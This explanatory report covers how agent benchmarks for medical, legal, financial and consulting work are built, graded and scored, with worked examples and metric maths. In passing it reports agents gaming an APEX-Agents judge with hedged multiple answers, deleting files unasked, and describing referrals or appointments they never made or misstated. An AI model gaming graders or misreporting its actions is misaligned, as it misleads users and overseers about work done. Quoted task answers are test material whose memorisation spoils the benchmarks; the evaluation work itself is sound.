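# What benchmarks for LLM agents in medical, legal, financial and operations tasks measure and where they mislead

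## How an agent benchmark turns work into a score

An agent benchmark tests whether a language model can complete a task. The testers give the model a goal, files and software, let it work, and then check what it produced. The model calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, repeating these steps until it submits an answer. Researchers call a model set up this way an agent. Such benchmarks now exist for medicine, law, finance and operations, and the public usually sees their results as a single percentage.

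A question-and-answer test needs much less setup than an agent benchmark. In MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, the model picks an option and a script compares it with an answer key. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) say the difference is that agent tests count a finished piece of work as success, rather than a matching label. The setup is more complicated because someone has to build the environment where the agent works. Checking is also harder, because the result may be a paragraph, a program or an edited spreadsheet, and no simple key covers all the acceptable versions.

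Unlike a score on a multiple-choice exam, an agent's score can depend on the computing resources available during the test. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, with different amounts of computing resources, and the scores at the two extremes differed by 6 percentage points. Standards for testing agents are still new. NAAIMES (2026), in a best-practice document for AI evaluation, left agent tests out of scope because they raise extra questions about reliability, scaffolding and the configuration of the test environment, though it expected many of its practices to apply to them.

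Agent benchmarks are only a few years old. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), one of the early suites, tested 27 models in eight environments, including a command line, a database, a card game, household chores in a text adventure and a web shop. GPT-4 came first in six of the eight, but Liu, Yu and colleagues still judged it unfit for practical use as an agent. Little of this resembled professional work. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) moved to customer service, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and must follow a written company policy. Yao, Shinn and colleagues named medicine, tax and law as domains for more capable agents later on. Benchmarks in those domains soon followed. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Mercor, tests agents on the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers.

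### The parts of a benchmark

A task consists of an instruction and a definition of what counts as carrying it out. It takes place in an environment, which is the set of files, databases, applications and simulated people that the agent acts on. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. This means that the environment is always in some state, and the agent's actions change that state. The agent sees only what its actions return, so it doesn't know what is in a spreadsheet it has never opened, and it has to choose each action based on what it has done and seen so far.

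Tools are the functions through which the agent reads or changes the environment, such as opening a PDF, searching the mailbox or running code. The scaffold is the software around the model that runs the loop, offers the tools and manages the model's memory. It is easy to overlook because leaderboards mostly list model names, but designing it involves choices. The scaffold in APEX-Agents starts each model with only a few tools, for finding other tools and for keeping a to-do list. When the conversation fills 70% of the text the model can take in at once, the scaffold summarises the older part and keeps the last ten messages. Another team might make different choices. On the dataset card for *APEX-Agents 1.1*, its September 2026 revision of the benchmark, Mercor warns that results from a different version of its agent code may not be comparable with the published leaderboard.

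A step limit caps the number of steps an agent can take in one attempt. APEX-Agents sets the limit at 250 and counts any longer attempt as a failure. Vidgen and colleagues found that agents were typically stuck in a loop by that point.

When the attempt ends, a grader decides whether it passed. The grader can be code, a person or another language model, known as an LLM judge. Yao and colleagues use code that compares the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced, and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. Many graders check the result of an attempt and ignore what the agent claims about it. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. Finally, the benchmark combines hundreds or thousands of verdicts into one aggregate score.

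### One task, from prompt to verdict

Vidgen and colleagues print one of their shorter tasks in full. The user asks for the price-to-earnings ratio of Kenvue (ticker KVUE), a consumer health company, to two decimal places. The prompt specifies both inputs: the share price implied by the discounted-cash-flow model, a spreadsheet that estimates a company's value from forecasts of its cash flow, and the diluted earnings per share from a set of annual financials with a given date. The calculation is a single division, so nearly all of the work is finding the two numbers. The benchmark's investment-banking environments hold 172 files on average.

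Before the prompt, the agent gets standing instructions that it must work independently, cannot ask for clarification, and should calculate with exact, unrounded values unless told otherwise. A sensible agent might then list the files, add a spreadsheet reader to its tools, and open the valuation model to find the implied share price. It might next open the annual financials to find the earnings figure, and divide the share price by that figure in a line of code. To finish, it has to call a tool that submits the final answer.

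APEX-Agents grades each attempt with a rubric, a list of true-or-false criteria written by professionals. The rubric for this task has one criterion, that the reply must give the ratio as 32.38. An LLM judge (Gemini 3 Flash in the original version) receives the prompt, the reply, a log of anything the agent changed, and the criterion, but not the trajectory, which is the full record of the attempt. The judge returns "met" or "not met" with a short explanation. Most tasks have more criteria, about four on average, and the agent passes a task only if it meets every one.

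The score depends on that one entry. An agent that rounds the share price to whole cents before dividing can end up a hundredth off, which is presumably why the standing instructions mention rounding. An agent that finds both inputs but makes a mistake in the division gets the same zero as one that never opened the spreadsheet. A lucky guess would pass, because the judge has no access to the steps the agent took.

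Whether an answer passes also depends on what the grader is told to check, so the same answer can pass in one version of a benchmark and fail in the next. Under the original rules, an agent could have given 32.38 along with a second ratio based on other assumptions, and a judge checking only for the right figure would have passed it. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, report that they noticed models raising their scores this way in July. Their new judge gives such an answer zero on that criterion.

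### From verdicts to a percentage

The usual headline figure is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a randomly chosen task passes. Vidgen and colleagues estimate it by running each agent eight times on each of 480 tasks, taking the share of runs that passed on each task, and averaging over tasks. Averaging the share of criteria met instead, which gives credit for partial work, raises the score of the best agent in their January 2026 results from 24.0% to 39.5%. The paper ranks agents by pass@1, but Mercor describes the average share of criteria as its primary metric on its leaderboard page, *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, so a quoted "APEX-Agents score" is ambiguous unless the metric is named.

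Running a task eight times is useful because a language model picks its words partly at random, and an early difference in wording can change the rest of the attempt. In τ-bench, results vary between runs even though the customer's instructions and the database's behaviour stay the same.

Two other measures summarise repeated runs, and their names are almost identical. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task passes. It became common in tests of programming, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave the standard way to estimate it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They also pointed out that it assumes an oracle that knows the tests and picks the best of the k attempts. A programmer with a good set of automatic checks has something close to that oracle, but a lawyer with eight draft memos, one of them correct, has no comparable way to identify the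 correct one.

Pass^k (say "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts pass. Yao and colleagues introduced it for jobs like customer service, where the agent has to get the same request right every time it comes in. Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. Write C(a,b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For that task the estimates are:

pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

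pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

For a task run n times, the pass^k estimate is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes, and the pass@k estimate is the share that contain at least one success. The benchmark's figure is the average of the estimates over all tasks.

If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, both formulas give 8/10 for k = 1. For k = 2 there are 45 possible pairs of runs, of which 28 contain two successes and one contains two failures. For k = 8 there are also 45 sets of runs. One contains only successes, and none contains only failures, because the agent failed only twice.

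| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 62.2% |
| 8 | 100% | 2.2% |

So the same ten runs support a figure of 100% and a figure of 2.2%, and both are correct.

The 2.2% may be far from the true value, though, because it comes from only ten runs. If the agent's true success rate on this task were 80% and its runs were independent, it would pass eight times in a row with probability 0.8^8, or 16.8%. Nine successes in the ten runs would have given an estimate of 20%, ten would have given 100%, and seven or fewer would have given zero. Weighted by their probabilities, the possible estimates average 16.8%, so the estimator is unbiased. But the estimate for a single task varies widely from one set of ten runs to another, so it is informative only when averaged over many tasks.

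A reader cannot work out pass^k from pass@1. An agent that always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does an agent that passes each task half of the time. But the first agent's pass^8 is 50%, while the second's is about 0.4%.

### Three claims that lean on one number

In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 led APEX-Agents 1.1 with a pass@1 of 68.6%. People use benchmark scores like this to claim that one model beats another, that AI can now do the kind of banking, consulting and legal work tested, or that a firm could hand the work over and stop checking it. Each claim needs different evidence. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) presents a view from testing theory that validity belongs to a particular reading or use of a score, not to the test itself. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) starts from a similar premise, that stronger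 claims need more evidence, and separates the case for interpreting a score from the case for deploying a system.

The most modest of these claims is that one system beats another. To support it, a benchmark must give both systems the same tasks, scaffold and limits, and use enough tasks and runs to rule out luck. The claim can hold even if the tasks are fairly unrealistic, because a flaw that hurts both systems equally doesn't change their order. But it often fails among the highest-scoring systems. In the January results, Gemini 3 Flash scored 24.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 23.0%, and Vidgen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them.

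A benchmark can show that a system can do a kind of work only if its tasks represent that work and a pass means the request was fulfilled. Zhu and colleagues break this into two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill in question. Outcome validity means that an agent gets a passing grade if and only if it completed the task successfully. In the Kenvue example, a stray email that quoted the finished ratio would break task validity, and a judge that accepted "about 32" would break outcome validity.

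*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes a related argument that a hypothetical score of 82% does not show that an agent has 82% of the intended capability unless someone has assessed the grading. For the widely used benchmarks it examines, nobody has done so in a form that the paper's model can quantify. APEX-Agents has better support for its grading because its makers compared their judge with human experts. But even a perfect grader would only establish that the agent can find two figures and divide them, not whether it would notice that the valuation model was wrong, which is probably more important for an analyst.

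To trust a system to work unsupervised, people need to know whether it succeeds every time, how it fails and how much harm the failures do, whether it flags uncertain answers, and how it performs with real clients and files. Pass@1 covers very little of this. The instructions in APEX-Agents forbid the agent to ask questions, though a careful junior would often ask one. Pass@1 also counts all failures the same. Vidgen and colleagues found 36 runs, 0.12% of the total, in which agents deleted files without being asked to. Such a run can still pass unless a criterion mentions the missing file.

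## What medical agent benchmarks test

Hospitals and clinics keep most of their patient information in electronic health records, which hold diagnoses, laboratory results, prescriptions, referrals and notes. Doctors read a patient's record before making decisions and then enter those decisions in it, so these records were a natural place to start testing medical agents. MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench, both from Stanford University, give the agent a working record server. HealthAgentBench, from Microsoft Research, adds scans and tissue slides. PatientAgentBench, from Amazon, has the agent talk with a simulated patient.

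### Looking things up and placing orders

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) uses a server holding the de-identified records of 100 Stanford patients, about 785,000 entries in all. Two internal medicine physicians wrote its 300 tasks from ten templates with blanks for the patient's details. Typical tasks are to find the latest magnesium result, record a blood pressure reading, or order a referral to orthopaedic surgery.

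The agent sees the clinician's request and a short note that a hospital's record administrators would supply. The note gives the current time, the codes the hospital uses and sometimes the medical rule to apply. In one template, the agent has to check a patient's potassium and order a supplement if it is low. The note sets the dose at 10 milliequivalents for every 0.1 below 3.5, so a patient at 3.2 should get 30. The agent has to find the right number, do the arithmetic and use the right code, but needs hardly any medical knowledge.

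The agent has nine functions, six for searching the record and three for adding to it. In each round it can send one read request, send one write request, or finish, and it fails if it goes past eight rounds. Half of the tasks only require looking something up, and code compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. The other half require changing the record, and hand-written rules check the contents of the agent's request.

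Those changes never reach the record. The server takes about 90 seconds to start, and Jiang and colleagues didn't want to restart it with clean data for every task. So their software checks that an order is readable as data, reports success to the agent and keeps the text for grading. This makes the test quicker to run, but it removes part of the job. A real server might reject an order with a missing field, and the agent would have to notice and fix it. An agent that looked up its order to check that it had gone through would find nothing.

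In 2025 the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, passed 69.67% of the tasks, including 85.33% of the lookups but only 54% of the tasks that involved a change. Some low scores had little to do with medicine. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced invalid actions in 54% of cases, often because it wrapped its requests in code markers that the instructions prohibited. The answer "The last HbA1C value is 5.4%" also failed, because the grader accepted only the number.

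Those scores are out of date. By July 2026 Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Cura 1T*, reported 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 91.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.4% for GPT-5.5. The gap between the first two is about seven tasks out of 300. Unlike in the original set-up, the models called tools in their native format instead of typing requests in a prescribed layout, and a running server received what they wrote. The team's own medical model, Cura 1T, reached 94.0%, and an intermediate version tuned for this one test reached 97.3%. They kept the benchmark's tasks out of the training data but generated practice examples with the same kinds of record entry, so some of the gain probably comes from familiarity with the format.

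On MedAgentBench, changing the scaffold can matter as much as changing the model. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, cites a follow-up paper in which GPT-4.1, a much older model, rose from 91.0% to 98.0% once it had a memory component. A high MedAgentBench score still shows that an agent can handle short, well-specified tasks in a medical record, but it no longer helps much in choosing between leading models.

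### A specialist's question from start to finish

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test on the same kind of server. Its 100 tasks come from real electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a question about a patient, and the specialist reads the record and replies with advice. The tasks span 21 specialties and take 27 tool calls on average, with a limit of 100 turns. GPT-5.5 did best but passed only 46.3% of the tasks, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 31.7%. These scores date from May 2026, and newer models have come out since.

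The agent starts with an instruction that states its role, the patient, the date and what it has to deliver, and it must search for everything else. Nine of its 14 tools search the patient's record, four create entries in it (prescriptions, orders for tests and referrals, appointments and messages), and one saves documents. Every attempt runs on a fresh server that holds the record and stores the agent's orders. Afterwards, code finds orders dated after the start of the task and checks the drug, dose and frequency, so detecting a faulty order doesn't depend on an LLM judge.

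Each task has between five and nine checkpoints, 670 in total, and they come in four kinds:

- Data retrieval: the agent looked up the facts that the decision depends on and brought them into its answer.
- Clinical reasoning: it interpreted those facts correctly, for example by calculating a stroke-risk score or choosing between treatments.
- Action execution: the prescription, test or referral exists in the record.
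- Documentation: the written note is complete, agrees with the record and recommends nothing unsafe.

Code grades the orders, and an LLM judge with a rubric grades most of the reasoning and notes. For values such as a risk score, code computes the correct figure from the record and compares it with the figure a language model extracts from the agent's note. A task passes only if every checkpoint passes. *InclusionMed* (2026), a newer suite that reuses the tasks, keeps this rule.

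One of the published failures shows how the checkpoints work. A 69-year-old woman has adrenal insufficiency, meaning her body makes too little of the hormone cortisol, and takes 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day to replace it. She writes that she is tired and has little appetite, unstable blood pressure and a fast heartbeat. The agent, acting as an endocrinologist, has to decide whether her dose is adequate and write a plan.

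Much depends on which form of the disease she has. In primary adrenal insufficiency, the adrenal glands themselves fail and make too little cortisol. They usually also stop making aldosterone, a hormone that controls salt and blood pressure. In secondary adrenal insufficiency, the glands still make aldosterone but lack the pituitary signal to make cortisol. This patient has the secondary form, which the benchmark's reference attributes to long-term use of steroid eye drops and opioids.

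Claude Opus 4.6 passed two of the six checkpoints that Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues list for this task on the project page. It retrieved her diagnoses, medications and laboratory results, but failed the retrieval checkpoint because it left the recorded diagnosis out of its answer. It then concluded from a high level of renin, another hormone involved in blood pressure, that she had the primary form, even though the aldosterone result it had retrieved was not low. Because of this mistake, it failed the reasoning checkpoint on her current treatment and recommended fludrocortisone, a substitute for aldosterone that she doesn't need and that can cause high blood pressure and fluid overload.

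The plan also included an urgent cardiology referral, but the agent never created it in the record, so it failed the action checkpoint. A colleague who read the plan would probably have assumed that the referral had been made. The final document repeated the wrong diagnosis and also failed. By elimination, the two passes were for a specific change to her hydrocortisone dose and a contingency plan in case she didn't improve.

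Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues found that outright wrong conclusions, like the one in this case, were rare in the two models they examined most closely, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. More often, the agent reached the right general answer but left out something the rubric required, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. The missing referral was typical, because most failures at action checkpoints happened when the agent described the right action in its note but never carried it out. A grader that read only the note would have missed these failures.

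Across the 12 models, about half of all failed checkpoints were reasoning checkpoints, and Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues call reasoning the main bottleneck. They may be right, but the figure is a share of failures, not a failure rate, so it depends on how many checkpoints test reasoning. In the adrenal task, three of the six do. If the same holds across the benchmark, about half the failures of an agent that was equally bad at everything would also be in reasoning.

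The reference answers also deserve some caution because each is based on one specialist's advice. Eleven clinicians, nine of them from internal medicine, checked that each task matched the specialist's answer and was clinically sound, but they were not asked to answer the question independently. Where good specialists would disagree, the agent has to agree with the one who wrote the consultation. The agent also cannot see images or consult outside references, and it can message the patient but gets no reply.

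### Scans, slides and large tables

Neither Stanford benchmark includes images, which make up much of a radiologist's or pathologist's work. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 75 tasks in nine categories that cover X-rays, CT and MRI scans, tissue slides, free text and tables of patient data. An earlier version had 54 tasks, so its scores are not directly comparable with newer ones.

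Here the agent works at a command line, with the patient files and standard analysis software already in place. It has between one and two hours, no web access, and brief instructions that don't specify a method. It often has to write its own programs. A single tissue slide measures roughly 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, so the agent has to find suspicious areas in an overview and zoom in on them. It saves its answer to a file, which a separate program grades.

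In the October 2026 results, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first of six agents, passing 43 of the 75 tasks (57.3%). GPT-6-astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each passed 50.7%. Each agent attempted each task once, so a difference of one or two tasks within a category is weak evidence that one agent is better.

| Category | Tasks | What a pass requires | Claude Opus 5.5 | Best of six agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
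| Correcting a chest X-ray report | 10 | No clinically significant error left | 50% | 60% |
| Findings on a chest CT | 10 | Every listed finding right | 20% | 30% |
| Tears on knee MRIs | 10 | All six answers right | 20% | 20% |
| Marking tumour areas on a slide | 10 | Close match with an expert's outline | 90% | 90% |
| Picking the slides with tumour | 10 | Exactly the right slides out of eight | 50% | 60% |
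| Finding errors in patient data | 8 | Every planted error found | 50% | 50% |
| Clinical calculations from records | 6 | Every answer right | 100% | 100% |
| Predicting new diagnoses | 6 | At least as accurate as a standard model | 83% | 100% |
| Predicting cancer survival | 5 | Better than two standard models on three measures | 100% | 100% |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 57.3% overall, but its results varied widely by type of task. It passed 16 of the 17 tasks in calculation and prediction, but only 9 of the 30 that involved reading X-rays, CTs and MRIs. A hospital that wanted help with radiology would learn very little from the overall score.

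The pass rules in the table are deliberately strict. An agent could pass a task with one yes-or-no question half the time by guessing, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues bundle several questions into one task and require all the answers to be right. Each MRI task asks about two kinds of tear in each of three patients, and an agent that guessed all six answers at random would pass one time in 64.

Because one wrong answer fails a whole task, the task score can be far lower than the agent's accuracy on individual questions. An agent that got each MRI question right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 53% of the tasks (0.9^6). The gap was larger in the calculation category, where GPT-5.6-sol answered 41 of the 51 questions correctly when they came in five separate groups but passed none of the tasks, because it made at least one mistake in every group. The 41 out of 51 is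 more useful for judging how often the agent gets a calculation right, while the zero matters more to someone who needs a whole batch to be free of errors.

Bundling questions into one task can also test whether an agent will organise and finish a long job, which the individual questions don't test. The calculation category has a sixth task that combines all 51 questions. Claude Opus 5 got 48 right in the separate groups but only 27 in the combined task. It stopped after about 14 minutes of the hour it had, leaving 24 calculations unattempted, and answered those with the most common answers from the practice examples. Claude Opus 5.5 split the work among four helper agents and got all 51 right.

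Under an all-or-nothing rule, a single mistake in the answer key can also fail a correct response. In one CT task, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the key on five of six findings but failed because it ruled out a hiatal hernia that the key listed as present. The key comes from the original radiology report, and no independent radiologist reviewed the disagreement. If the report was wrong, an agent that read the scan correctly would have failed.

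The prediction tasks have a different weakness in that passing depends on how well the standard model does. For new diagnoses, a model's score is the chance that it ranks a patient who develops the disease above one who doesn't. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed on high blood pressure with 0.746 because the standard model scored only 0.673, but it failed on pancreatic cancer with 0.898 because the standard model scored 0.920. A pass shows that the agent can build a model that predicts about as well as a conventional one, but not that the predictions are good enough to act on.

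HealthAgentBench covers diagnosis from images, tissue sample assessment, research and data management. Its agents don't place orders, choose treatments or talk to anyone, so a high score is not evidence of how well an agent would handle bedside care.

### Talking to the patient

In all of these tests a professional has already decided what needs doing. Patients often don't know what they need, and someone who wants a refill may mention a worrying symptom only when asked. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests ten models on the same 1,200 scenarios with a simulated patient, a language model given a medical history, a backstory and a personality, such as anxious, terse or sceptical.

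The agent sees the patient's profile, including current medications, but not the backstory or the reason for getting in touch, so it has to ask about them. It has 15 tools for booking appointments, handling prescriptions, reaching a doctor remotely and updating personal details. A conversation can last up to 15 turns. Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, read the backstory and the whole exchange, including the tool calls, and score the exchange from 1 to 5 on six dimensions. The pass mark is an average of 3.

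| Model | Task completion | Workflow accuracy | Clinical safety | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 99% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 95% | 94% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93% | 58% | 56% | 32% |

Triage means finding out how urgent a problem is and directing the patient to the right level of care. A test based only on the record would miss the triage failures in the row for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model nearly always did what the patient requested and mostly used its tools correctly, yet it passed on triage in barely a third of conversations. Vatanparvar and colleagues describe two hypothetical agents that both make their bookings without a technical error. One books the appointment straight away. The other first asks about the symptoms, finds that the patient's medications may be interacting, and moves the patient to an urgent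 video visit. A grader that checked only whether the tool calls were valid would give both full marks.

The agents were generally good at recognising obvious emergencies. They did worse on routine requests from patients with complicated conditions, where they often processed a refill or a change of pharmacy without asking any clinical questions. Such a patient may have a new side effect, or several mild symptoms that are serious together.

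Medication safety also depends on what the agent says. GPT-5.5 declined to arrange a beta-blocker, a heart and blood pressure drug, for a patient with asthma, and Claude Sonnet 5 turned down a request for the opioid oxycodone from a patient whose record showed treatment with buprenorphine. A refusal leaves no order in the record, so it looks the same there as doing nothing. Qwen3-Next-80B told patients to stop or hold medications without advising them to check with a doctor. Some Claude models booked an appointment for 3 July but told the patient it was on 2 July, so the patient would come on the wrong day even though the database would be correct.

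The triage figures may be inaccurate. The two models used as judges also scored highest, and although they did not see which model they were grading, they may still have favored answers that resembled their own. Vatanparvar and colleagues compared the judges with clinicians on 75 conversations and found that their triage scores were within one point of each other 84% of the time. On a five-point scale with a pass mark of 3, a one-point difference is often enough to turn a pass into a fail. The judges also scored triage about half a point lower than the clinicians did, so clinicians would probably have passed more of these conversations.

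Scores also depend on the agent's instructions. All ten models used a deliberately basic prompt. When Vatanparvar and colleagues added clinical screening and safety rules to the instructions, without changing the model, pass rates rose to nearly 99% on every dimension. They based those rules on the failures the benchmark had exposed, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. Still, a poor triage score may reflect missing instructions more than a lack of ability, so a clinic considering a product needs results for that product.

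### Where the tests stop

Together, these benchmarks test whether an agent can find information in a record, place orders, write notes, analyse images and handle a short conversation. None of them measures whether patients get better. Their graders compare the agent's work with a specialist's advice, a label, a statistical model or a rubric, and only trials in clinics can show whether following the agent's advice helps patients.

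They also barely test care over time. Treatment often works by trial and adjustment. A doctor might change a dose, wait two weeks, and change it again based on the new results. In the adrenal task, the agent has to write down what should happen if the patient doesn't improve, but the task includes no follow-up visit. In PatientAgentBench, the agent books appointments up to 14 days ahead, but the test ends before any of them takes place.

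Teamwork is the other large gap. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that their benchmark left out the coordination between teams that real cases typically require. PhysicianBench draws on exchanges between two doctors, but the agent cannot ask the referring doctor questions. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) partly fills this gap with 324 sessions in which the agent assists a physician, interviews a simulated patient and works in the medical record. These four-turn sessions are still far from the work of a ward team that shares responsibility for a patient over several days.

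## What legal and financial agent benchmarks test

Lawyers, bankers and accountants work from facts spread across contracts, spreadsheets, emails and published law, whereas a doctor can find most of what matters about a patient in one health record. Someone has to gather the facts of a deal or dispute before the main work starts. In some benchmarks the agent gets a closed folder of project files, while in others it can search the web and court decisions. The required output also varies, and can be a single figure, a memo or a corrected set of accounts.

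### Banking, consulting and corporate law in one test

The January 2026 version of APEX-Agents, the source of the Kenvue task, divides its 480 tasks equally among investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and sets them in 33 simulated projects. To build each project, Vidgen and colleagues gave a team of professionals roles such as partner or analyst, had one person play the client, and let them work on an invented assignment for five to ten days. In one project, consultants plan a wellness company's expansion into new countries. The emails, spreadsheets and slide decks the teams produced, about 166 files per project, became the agents' environment.

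The professionals then wrote tasks that an agent can complete from those files alone. Web search is off to keep results reproducible, and the agent may not ask questions. Legal research, the most common kind of task for the lawyers, therefore tests whether the agent can find an answer in a folder that is certain to contain it.

| Profession | Most common kinds of task | Estimated time per task | Tasks that require a file | Best pass@1 at launch |
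|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment banking | Sensitivity analysis (46), discounted-cash-flow models (42), valuation (28) | 1.4 hours | 27 | 27.3% (GPT-5 and GPT-5.2) |
| Management consulting | Scenario analysis (35), survey and interview analysis (31), benchmarking (26) | 1.7 hours | 11 | 22.7% (GPT-5.2) |
| Corporate law | Legal research (47), contract review (30), risk assessment (24) | 2.4 hours | 20 | 25.9% (Gemini 3 Flash) |

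Only 58 of the 480 tasks require the agent to create or edit a file. The rest call for a typed reply, which in banking is often a single number. The three best agents scored 5 to 7 points lower on the file tasks, so a larger share of these tasks would probably have lowered scores.

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest overall score at launch, 24.0%, but models with similar overall scores could differ widely by profession. GPT-5 scored 18.3% overall and Gemini 3 Pro 18.4%, yet GPT-5 passed more of the banking tasks (27.3% to 18.8%) and Gemini 3 Pro passed more of the legal ones (23.9% to 15.3%).

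The professionals who wrote the tasks could try them on leading models of the time and revise them in response. This is a sensible way to make a test that lasts, but it selects for tasks those models got wrong, so the 24.0% is also not an estimate of how much ordinary professional work an agent could do in January.

### How the tasks compare with a working week

Before building the benchmark, Vidgen and colleagues asked 227 professionals from Mercor's own talent marketplace how they spend their time. Their answers are estimates and may not hold for every firm, but they give a rough idea of how much of each job the tasks could cover.

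| Share of working time | Financial analysts | Consultants | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core work | 47.2% | 43.5% | 50.0% |
| Meetings | 14.7% | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| Messages and other communication | 13.5% | 14.7% | 12.8% |
| Administration | 10.4% | 10.1% | 11.1% |
| Learning | 8.3% | 7.1% | 11.4% |
| Non-productive time | 6.0% | 5.9% | 4.5% |

APEX-Agents tests only core work, which takes up 47% of the time across the three professions. Its projects contain emails and chats, but the agent reads them as background and doesn't have to run a meeting or get an answer from a colleague.

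Within core work, the tasks match how professionals spend their time well in some areas. Financial modelling is the analysts' largest core activity, at 23.5% of core time, and the banking tasks are mostly about financial models. Research takes 24.9% of lawyers' core time and makes up 29% of the legal tasks. The match is much worse for presentations. Consultants spend 15.1% of their core time preparing and giving them, but only six tasks in the whole benchmark ask for a new or edited presentation. Customer contact takes about a tenth of core time for both consultants and lawyers, but no task includes it because the agent gets one message and sends one result.

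Even a perfect score in banking would therefore cover only part of a banker's week. Financial modelling, the best-covered activity, takes up about 11% of the week (23.5% of 47.2%). Brand and Burnham (2026) review APEX-Agents and two similar tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. They expect higher scores to accompany more practical usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

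### What changed in version 1.1

The top score on version 1.1 in September 2026 was 68.6%, almost three times the best score in January. Much of that increase is real progress, but the two scores come from different tests.

Mercor halved the benchmark to 240 tasks, 80 per profession, in 31 projects. Bennett and colleagues describe three audits in which experts checked that each task had a single correct answer and that the agent could determine it. Where the original left a detail open, such as whether a calculation should use the mean or the median, they added it to an email, a spreadsheet or another project document. The new instructions tell agents that such details may be in the files and forbid the hedged answers that the new judge rejects. Mercor also lowered the step limit from 250 to 100.

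Bennett and colleagues report that the clearer tasks, which are easier to pass, raised scores overall. But the stricter treatment of hedged answers lowered some scores, by more than 20% in a few older models. Subtracting 24.0 from 68.6 does not give the net effect of these changes.

But scores had already risen a lot on the original tasks, so the new version cannot explain all of the improvement. Shortly before the switch, Mercor listed GPT-6 Astra first in law with 67.9% and in consulting with 67.3%, and Claude Fable 5.1 first in banking with 55.7%. These are probably average shares of criteria met, Mercor's main metric at the time. The best agent in January scored 39.5% on that measure.

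Version 1.1 also tests whether an agent thinks to check how its firm likes things done, which the original mostly didn't. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the project's messages in 93.1% of its runs, whereas Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%. Those two models did much better on a task when they searched, so Bennett and colleagues think that failing to search lowered their scores.

By November 2026, *APEX Benchmarks*, Mercor's overview of its leaderboards, listed Gemini 4 Carbon first on APEX-Agents at 84.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 third at 80.1%. The overview doesn't label the metric, so part of the gap between these scores and 68.6% could come from counting partly met rubrics.

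### Legal research with checkable citations

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can find the law needed to advise a client and check that it still applies. Practising attorneys wrote its 413 questions about US law around invented facts, and each question took about four hours of attorney time. The agent can search the web and a database of court opinions, read and store what it finds, and take up to three hours. Unlike in APEX-Agents, the agent isn't given a folder containing the relevant material.

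In one of the public questions, a Virginia haulage company chooses two refrigerated trailers, and a finance company buys them from the manufacturer and leases them to the haulage company for 60 months. After four months the cooling fails, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the haulage company stops paying. The task is to determine whether it can stop paying and whether the finance company is responsible for the trailers.

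The answer to both is no. Virginia law treats the arrangement as a finance lease, in which the lessor essentially provides money. The haulier must keep paying once it has accepted the trailers, even if they break down, and its claim for the defects is against the bankrupt manufacturer.

An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion in the rubric and its citations pass a check. On the trailer question, which has 12 criteria, Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight authorities, all genuine, but failed because it missed one criterion. Kimi K2.6 met all 12 but also failed, because it cited no authority.

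The strict grading lowers scores substantially. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the 13 models in the paper, answered 42.9% of the questions fully correctly but earned 85.4% of the available points under partial credit. Someone who saw only the partial-credit score might think the model could do most legal research. Drozdov and colleagues argue that the missing points were rarely trivial. Across all models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one of the most heavily weighted criteria, which include the central legal conclusion.

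Some of the other failures would matter less to a lawyer. In 4.3% of runs, the answer met every criterion but a link was invalid or led to something other than the authority it named. Such a run gets a zero whether the case was fabricated, which is serious, or the address was mistyped, which a supervising lawyer could fix in a minute. The link check also cannot show whether a genuine case supports the argument, so assessing that depends on the rubric and the judge.

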